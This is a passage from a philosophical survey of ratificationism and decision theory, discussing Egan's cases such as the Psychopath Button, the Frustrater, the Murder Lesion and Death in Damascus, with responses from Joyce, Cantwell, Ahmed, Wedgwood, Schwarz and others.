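No option is ratifiable. Causal decision theory recommends a box whatever the agent's credences are, since the causal expected utilities of the two boxes always add up to 100 and at least one must be 50 or more. Spencer and Wells think the agent is rationally required to take the envelope. They assume she can't randomise, or that the predictor would punish her for it. They also give a more ordinary version, in which a commuter can take a ferry or either of two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which changes from day to day. Commuters think alike, so whichever highway he picks is probably the slow one.

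Lexical ratificationism recommends the envelope. No option is ratifiable, so the rule goes by V, which is 40 for the envelope and 0 for each box. (A version that used U here would recommend a box.) The closed-set rule wrongly rejects the envelope. The two boxes lead to each other, and the envelope leads to both, but neither box leads to the envelope. The envelope is therefore left off the shortlist, and the agent has to take a box that she can be sure is empty.

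Spencer and Wells, discussing a related case, give a good answer to a defender who says that this is just Newcomb's problem again, where the irrational do well. One-boxers get rich because they choose in rooms that contain over a million dollars, while two-boxers usually choose in rooms with only a thousand. In the Frustrater, there is $140 on the table whatever the agent is like, so a richer room doesn't explain why people who take the envelope do better than people who take boxes.

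The related case is a bigger problem for the closed-set rule, or for Spencer and Wells, depending on one's view of dominance. An agent presses a white or a black button and gets the contents of the matching box. The predictor puts $100 in the box he expects her not to choose and nothing in the other. She earns an extra $5 for using her right hand, but he predicts her choice correctly 90% of the time when she does and only 50% of the time when she uses her left. V is therefore 15 for pressing either button with the right hand and 50 for pressing either with the left. Spencer and Wells say she must use her left hand, although pressing the same button with her right would pay $5 more in every state. No rule that always rejects dominated options can give this verdict, and Spencer and Wells acknowledge that many decision theorists treat the ban on dominated options as sacrosanct. The original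 Frustrater is better evidence against the closed-set rule, since no option dominates the envelope.

The envelope misses the shortlist because, supposing that she takes it, she could get $10 more from a box. Supposing that she takes a box, she could get $100 more from the other. The arrows record which option is better and ignore by how much. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, gives a formula for the missing quantity, which he takes from Gallow. The "improvement news" that A carries about itself and B is

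U(A | A) − U(B | A)

A negative figure is a shortfall, and one possible rule is to choose the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. The worst shortfall is 10 for the envelope and 100 for each box, so the agent takes the envelope. Paul refrains, because his worst shortfall is 8 if he refrains and 85 if he doesn't. But in Gupta's case the worst shortfall is 1 for cigars, 1 for cigarettes and 0 for not smoking, so the rule recommends not smoking, the advice that Egan found absurd.

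Spencer and Wells reject lexical ratificationism as well, using a case that Skyrms published in 1984. It involves money under three shells and has the same payoffs used earlier to illustrate Gupta's lesions, with one ratifiable option worth $1 and two unratifiable ones worth $9 each. They say the lexical rule goes wrong by treating ratifiability as infinitely valuable when it isn't a value at all. Much the same is true of the closed-set rule's shortlist, because an option that isn't on it loses however much higher its V is.

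### Does ranking by V manage the news?

Lewis accused evidential decision theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and both the lexical rule and the closed-set rule use V to make the final choice. Where one option is better in every state, the charge doesn't apply to the closed-set rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI investor who may be about to lose $150 million in a scandal. A researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the investor perfectly. He sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor won't. V is −100 million for paying and −150 million for refusing, so evidential decision theory recommends paying, though paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Refusing saves $100 million either way, is the only ratifiable option, and is what both rules recommend.

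The charge does apply where several options survive. Suppose that, for Sobel's man in the cinema, popcorn has a value of 10 and the trip to get it has a value of −1. His credence that there is any popcorn left is 0.05 at present, 0.95 given that he goes and 0.01 given that he stays. Both options are ratifiable. Staying has a V of 0 and going has a V of 8.5, so under both rules he should go, because his going would be good news. Yet the causal expected utility of going is −0.5, since he is 95% sure that the vendor has sold out and going won't change that.

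A defender can avoid some of these problems by using V only to choose an option within each minimal closed set, and then using U to choose between the selected options. The man in the cinema now stays in his seat, and Paul still refrains, because pressing and refraining belong to the same set. In Gupta's case the agent smokes unless she is already confident that she won't, and Spencer and Wells give the same kind of advice for the three shells. But this only partly satisfies Egan's demands, since an agent who is convinced that she will give up smoking is advised to do so.

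Within a loop, V is harder to replace. Ranking Paul's options by U would favour pressing the button, by 5 to 0. Schwarz argues in *Back to ratificationism?* that V does no better in such cases. In his example, the earlier choice between a black and a white box without the option of leaving both shut, V favours black by $2 to $1. But as the agent reaches for the black box, she knows that the white one contains $1,000,000 and that anyone who had looked inside would tell her to open it. Schwarz finds choosing black here just as irrational as one-boxing.

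Someone who knew Paul's mind would very probably tell him to press the button, too. If that is enough to rule out a choice, Paul should not refrain, and Egan's main example loses its force. A ratificationist could reply that Paul gives up only 8 on average by refraining, while the agent who opens the black box gives up $999,998. That seems a fair distinction, but it isn't reflected in V, because the V of the box she opens doesn't depend on what she could have had from the other box. The right answer about Paul is therefore weak evidence that V is the right way to choose within a loop.

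## Whether causal decision theory needed the repair

Gustafsson accepts Egan's verdicts and changes the rule to fit them. Others doubt that causal decision theory needed this change. James Joyce and John Cantwell think Egan misapplies the theory. Arif Ahmed thinks that if the theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. Ralph Wedgwood agrees with Egan about the cases but thinks ratifiability is the wrong remedy.

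### Joyce's deliberating agent

In his 2012 defence in *Synthese*, Joyce holds that Egan applies the theory too early, before the agent has used the evidence that her own inclination provides. Soares and Levinstein (2017) set out the reasoning step by step in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. An agent works out that one act has the higher causal expected utility. She regards herself as someone who maximises it, so she becomes more confident that she will do that act. If the act is evidence about the state of the world, her credences in the states change too, and she has to recalculate.

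Joyce's version of the Murder Lesion comes with exact figures. One person in five has the lesion. Of those who have it, eight in ten can bring themselves to shoot the despot Alfred, and they always miss. Of those who don't, one in ten shoots, and they always hit. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and refraining is worth 0. An agent who knows only this has a credence of 0.2 that she has the lesion, so

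U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

and shooting looks better. But her credence in the lesion would be about 0.67 given that she shoots and 0.05 given that she refrains. If these conditional credences stay fixed, the value of shooting falls as she becomes more confident that she will shoot:

| Credence that she will shoot | Credence in the lesion | U of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 7.9 |
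| 0.24 | 0.200 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.237 | 0.5 |
| 0.32 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.298 | −1.9 |
| 1 | 0.667 | −16.7 |

Her credence that she will shoot starts at 0.24 and rises, because shooting looks better. If it passes 0.32, refraining looks better and it falls. As long as she adjusts gradually, it settles at 0.32, where her credence that she has the lesion is 0.25 and the two acts tie. Joyce then permits either act. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, thinks that at that point the theory determines only what she should believe, not what she should do.

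This explains why she shouldn't shoot on the basis of the first calculation. It doesn't explain Egan's intuition that she should refrain, because a tie leaves her free to shoot. A small reward for refraining would break an ordinary tie, but it doesn't break this one. If someone pays her an extra 1 for refraining, the balance point moves to a credence of about 0.28 that she will shoot, and she is indifferent again. With the payoffs used earlier for the Psychopath Button, Paul ends up about 9% confident that he will press. Soares and Levinstein think this brings the causal theory close to the right answer. But Paul's confidence that he won't press is not a reason against pressing, and if he does press, Joyce's theory gives no grounds for criticising him.

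A defender can say that by this stage there is nothing left to criticise. If the agent lets a coin decide, and the coin has nothing to do with the lesion, then shooting is no further evidence that she has it, and shooting really is as good as refraining. That seems right, but the case doesn't say that a coin decides. If the lesion still helps to determine who shoots at the end of deliberation, shooting is still bad news. Soares and Levinstein imagine a nearly perfect correlation. The balance point is still at a credence of 0.25 in the lesion, so a quarter of such agents shoot, nearly all of them miss, and the average result is −7.5, when never shooting would have brought 0. (They say that agents shoot with 25% probability however strong the correlation is. With Joyce's own figures it is 32%, since the credence in shooting equals the credence in the lesion only when the correlation is perfect.)

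They also use a case of Ahmed's in which deliberation doesn't help. Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. Each of you will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and you will live only if you are in different cities. He has already predicted your choice perfectly, but he can't predict a truly random coin, which you may buy for $1 to choose for you. If life is worth 1,000, the causal expected utilities of the two cities always add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more. Buying the coin has an expected utility of 499. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends the coin, although you are sure to die without it and have an even chance of living with it.

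The coin plays much the same role as the envelope in the Frustrater. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that causal decision theory rejects the safe option there only if we assume the agent is risk-neutral. An agent who is evenly divided between the two boxes faces an even chance of $100 or nothing, and a cautious person could prefer the envelope's certain $40. Alternatively, a causal decision theorist can hold that risk aversion is irrational and dismiss the intuition favouring the envelope. But caution doesn't justify paying for the coin, because for an agent evenly divided between the cities, staying put offers the same chance of survival and saves her a dollar.

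Other recent work also suggests that more deliberation won't produce a verdict. Simon Huttegger's deliberative theory reconciled the evidential and causal recommendations in Newcomb problems. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends it to unstable cases and finds that it gives no resolute answer on a plausible account of the "tickle", the inner sign of how the agent is inclined to act. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds the same instability in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can also bet on whether the predictor was wrong. It discusses a proposal by Spencer and Wells to disallow rules based on quantities to which the agent lacks "stable access". The causal expected utility of shooting is one such quantity, since it changes as the agent makes up her mind. Evidential value can stay at −16.7 throughout, but a causal decision theorist will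 say that this stability is no improvement because evidential value is the wrong quantity to measure.

### Cantwell's two descriptions

Cantwell thinks Egan's cases are not counterexamples. In his view, Egan rejects the causal theory's evaluation on the basis of one description of the decision, while the theory's evaluation is based on another, inconsistent description. The earlier figures for the Psychopath Button illustrate the objection. The theory favours pressing if Paul is 95% confident that he is not a psychopath. Pressing looks terrible if he is 95% confident that he is one, but in that case the theory also favours refraining, by 85.

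Egan could reply that Paul has both credences before he acts, 0.05 unconditionally and 0.95 conditional on pressing. Egan thinks the conditional credence should guide Paul's choice and causal decision theorists think it shouldn't, so pointing out that they rely on different credences doesn't show who is right.

Cantwell treats decision theory as a theory of decision making, and addresses the difficulty of keeping an unratifiable intention by considering how the agent should update on her own decision. If Paul conditionalises on having decided to press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.95 and he can't bring himself to press. He could instead update by "imaging", which moves his credence in each possibility to the most similar possibility in which he has decided to press. Deciding to press doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so his credence stays at 0.05 and he can go ahead. Cantwell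 offers this as a practical argument for imaging in cases where it is the only way for an agent to bring herself to do the best act. But if nearly everyone who decides to press is a psychopath, Paul ignores excellent evidence about himself by updating this way, and the fact that his low credence helps him press the button is no evidence that it is accurate.

Some causal decision theorists avoid the problem by counting intentions, not acts, as the options. If Paul foresees that he would abandon an intention to press, then forming it gets him nothing and wastes some effort, so he should intend to refrain from the start. This gives Egan's verdict without a tie. But Paul would also have a reason to abandon an intention to refrain, since pressing would then look better by 8. The defence therefore needs a further rule that a risk to his life justifies reconsidering and a missed benefit of 8 does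 not. That rule is sensible, but the defence then relies on it to reach the verdict that Egan said causal decision theory could not reach.

### Parity with Newcomb's problem

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute causal decision theory, Egan's don't either, and that either way they add nothing to the case against it. Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, borrows the form of the argument from a later paper of Ahmed's, "Push the Button". In this argument, Egan's original button is called the Death's Head Button, and there is a second button, the Blue Button, which also kills all psychopaths. Pressing the Blue Button costs a small fee and is no evidence of being a psychopath.

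1. If Paul can only press Blue or refrain, he should press Blue, because he is probably not a psychopath.
2. If he has to press one of the buttons, the choice has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Death's Head saves him the fee whether or not he is a psychopath, and pressing it is merely bad news. A two-boxer should therefore press Death's Head.
3. If he may press either button or refrain, Blue is still better than refraining and Death's Head is still better than Blue. Unless every option is irrational, it is rational to press Death's Head.
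4. Taking away Blue, an inferior option, can't make Death's Head irrational. So it is rational to press the button in Egan's case.

Ahmed concludes that a two-boxer should press. Noonan agrees with Egan that pressing is irrational, and concludes that two-boxing is too. The argument supports either conclusion, depending on which verdict one is surer of. That is awkward for anyone who uses the argument to defend causal decision theory, because almost everybody rejects pressing, according to Egan, while philosophers have long disagreed about Newcomb's problem.

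A two-boxer who agrees with Egan has to reject one of the steps, and step 3 is the weakest. With a fee of 1 and the earlier payoffs and credences, the sums are:

| Supposed choice | U of refraining | U of Blue | U of Death's Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Blue | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Death's Head | 0 | −86 | −85 |

Blue is better than refraining by 7 if Paul supposes that he won't press Death's Head, but worse by 86 if he supposes that he will. Noonan anticipates this and replies that considering a further option can't deprive Paul of the argument he already had for preferring Blue. But that argument assumed that Paul probably isn't a psychopath, and on the supposition that he will press Death's Head, he probably is one.

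Noonan's defence of Egan's verdict also helps the two-boxer, since it relies on the fact that two-boxing dominates and pressing doesn't. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, so the parity argument depends entirely on steps 3 and 4.

Rejecting step 3 has a drawback, however. A two-boxer won't choose Blue while Death's Head is available, because Death's Head is better by 1 in every state. If she agrees with Egan, she won't press Death's Head either, so she refrains, although she would have pressed Blue if Death's Head hadn't been available. Many people would probably say that she should press Blue, but then she gives up 1 in every state and gains only better news about herself. Anyone who finds that sensible has some reason to reconsider one-boxing.

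### Wedgwood's comparative values

Wedgwood accepts this consequence. He denies that a rational ranking of two options must stay the same when a third becomes available, because in his theory the ranking depends on how all the available options compare with one another. We can't affect which state of the world we are in, so he thinks a decision should depend only on the differences between the options within each state, not on whether the state is pleasant or nasty.

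The theory gives each state a benchmark, which is the average utility of the options in that state. An option's comparative value in the state is its utility minus the benchmark. The agent weights these figures by her credences given that she chooses the option, as in evidential decision theory, and picks the option with the highest total. In Newcomb's problem two-boxing scores 500 and one-boxing −500, whatever the credences. For the Psychopath Button, with the figures used earlier,

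press: 0.95 × (−45) + 0.05 × 5 = −42.5

refrain: 0.02 × 45 + 0.98 × (−5) = −4

so Paul should refrain. In Joyce's Murder Lesion, shooting scores about −8.3 and refraining −3.9, a definite verdict where Joyce has a tie.

With two options, each option's score is half the amount by which it beats or falls short of the other, supposing the agent chooses it. An option therefore scores below zero exactly when it is unratifiable. So although Wedgwood rejects ratifiability as a requirement, his theory never prefers an unratifiable option to a ratifiable one in a choice between two. It also takes account of how much the agent gives up, which evidential value doesn't. In Schwarz's choice between a black and a white box, it recommends white, because she falls short by $999 if she chooses white and by $999,998 if she chooses black.

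The theory handles the harder three-option cases too. In Gupta's case, with the earlier figures, smoking cigars and smoking cigarettes each score 2.7, while not smoking scores 0.7. In the Frustrater, the envelope scores −6.7 and each box scores −46.7.

The difficulty lies in deciding which options go into the average. We could always do something dreadful, such as giving all our money to the politician we most despise. If the average includes enough acts that are about equally terrible in every state, the benchmark is nearly the same everywhere, and the theory ranks the remaining options by evidential value. Wedgwood illustrates this with a choice between two boxes. If the predictor foresaw Left, there is $100 in Left and $120 in Right. If he foresaw Right, there is $500 in Right and $1,000 in Left. The theory recommends Left, until the insane options enter the average and it recommends Right.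 (Many of the philosophers he asked didn't share his preference for Left in the first place.)

He suggests leaving out dominated options and options that the agent is virtually certain she will never choose, though he isn't sure how best to set the benchmark. Leaving out options by credence as well as dominance can leave her with none. For a committed one-boxer, two-boxing drops out because she is virtually certain that she won't do it, and one-boxing drops out because two-boxing dominates it.

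*Egan and Agents* proposes a smaller change, a modified evidential theory with a test for when evidential value misleads. The agent holds fixed a hypothesis about a feature that matters to her and correlates with her acts but isn't caused by them. Smoking is better whether or not she has the lesion, so evidential value misled her. For Paul, pressing is better if he is not a psychopath and refraining is better if he is, so he has no similar reason to distrust the evidential advice to refrain.

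Functional decision theory, which Soares and Levinstein defend, evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure instead of her individual act. It recommends one-boxing, because an accurate predictor must have run something like the same procedure. In the Psychopath Button, they assume that being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various circumstances, which the decision procedure determines. If Paul's procedure had the output "press", he would be a psychopath, so he should refrain. The verdict depends on this assumption. If psychopathy is instead a condition that partly controls what people do, as the lesion does, the case resembles the Murder Lesion. In the version of that case Soares and Levinstein work out, the lesion makes some people shoot or abstain automatically, and the decision procedure determines only what the others do. The procedure's output is then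 no evidence about the lesion, and the theory recommends shooting. They also concede that the theory needs an account, which nobody yet has, of what would be true if a fixed mathematical function had a different output.

### Ratificationism since Egan

Ratificationism still has some defenders. Schwarz agrees with Joyce that Paul can't stably settle on either act, but concludes that he ought to remain undecided, not that he may do as he likes. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz counts indecision as an option partly because he thinks agents choose between states of mind, not acts. Deciding to go to Aleppo itself has effects, such as hiring a horse, and an agent should take these into account. Ratifiability then has an advantage over gradual deliberation, which can lead to the wrong option. In his case of the two boxes and the cent, an agent who starts out nearly certain that she will open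 neither box becomes fully certain of it if she deliberates gradually. A rule that selects the best ratifiable option leads her directly to indecision between the boxes.

Indecision is less attractive for Paul, because the button stays unpressed if he never makes up his mind. If psychopaths are as rare among people who dither as among people who refrain, pressing will look better to him again. Schwarz adds in a later post, *Decision problems without equilibria*, that some problems have neither a ratifiable act nor a stable state of indecision. He is not sure what to say about them, and wonders whether the answer would also be a reason to relax the ratifiability condition.

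Dziurosz-Serafinowicz defends the strictest version, principled ratificationism, which never permits an unratifiable option, even when, as in Paul's case, no option is ratifiable. The lexical rule permits an unratifiable option in that situation, and a rule that recommends smoking in Gupta's case has to permit one even when another option is ratifiable. The strict rule has an advantage when an agent is choosing only whether to gather free evidence before a later decision, because it never forbids gathering the evidence and causal decision theory sometimes does.

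His example, adapted from Patrick Maher, involves a psychologist called Finkelstein, who has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. The agent may bet that the black box's coin shows heads, which is worth 1 if she wins and −2 if she loses. She may look in the white box first. Finkelstein has predicted, with 60% reliability, whether she will look, and has left the black box's coin heads up if he predicted that she would. Suppose her credence in heads is 0.6 given that she looks and 0.4 given that she doesn't. Given that she looks, her credence is equally likely to become 0.8, in which case she will bet, or 0.4, in which case she won't.

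If she supposes that she looks, looking is worth 0.2 and not looking is worth 0, because she wouldn't bet without looking. Looking is therefore ratifiable. But if she is now nearly certain that she won't look, her credence in heads is close to 0.4, and the causal expected utility of looking is about −0.03. She foresees that looking would make her more optimistic about the black box without affecting its coin, so she would bet too readily. According to causal decision theory, she shouldn't look if her credence that she will look is below about 14%.

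Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's figures differ because he assumes that looking is evidence about the black box and that not looking isn't. This is impossible when the agent has only two options and might take either, because if looking raises the probability of heads, not looking must lower it. His result doesn't need the assumption, though. Any bet the agent would make without looking is also available after looking, so looking can't be worse by the credences she has on the supposition that she looks. The result does require that the later choice, here the bet, not be evidence about the states. It therefore doesn't cover an agent who can gather free evidence before deciding whether to press Egan's button.

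He calls Gustafsson's rule "iterated general ratificationism", which suggests a test that the agent applies repeatedly, and lists it among the causal versions of ratificationism. He puts Egan's lexical rule on the same list, so the word "causal" doesn't show whether Gustafsson's rule ranks options by U or by V. He leaves open whether his result extends to these other rules.

It doesn't for the lexical rule. Suppose Finkelstein leaves the coin heads up when he predicts that the agent won't look. Her credence in heads is then 0.9 given that she doesn't look and 0.1 given that she does. Suppose also that nothing in the white box could make her confident enough to bet. Not looking has an evidential value of 0.7, and looking has 0. Both options are ratifiable, so the lexical rule ranks them by evidential value and forbids her to look. The strict rule permits either. Gustafsson's rule will also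 forbid looking if it chooses between ratifiable options by their evidential value.
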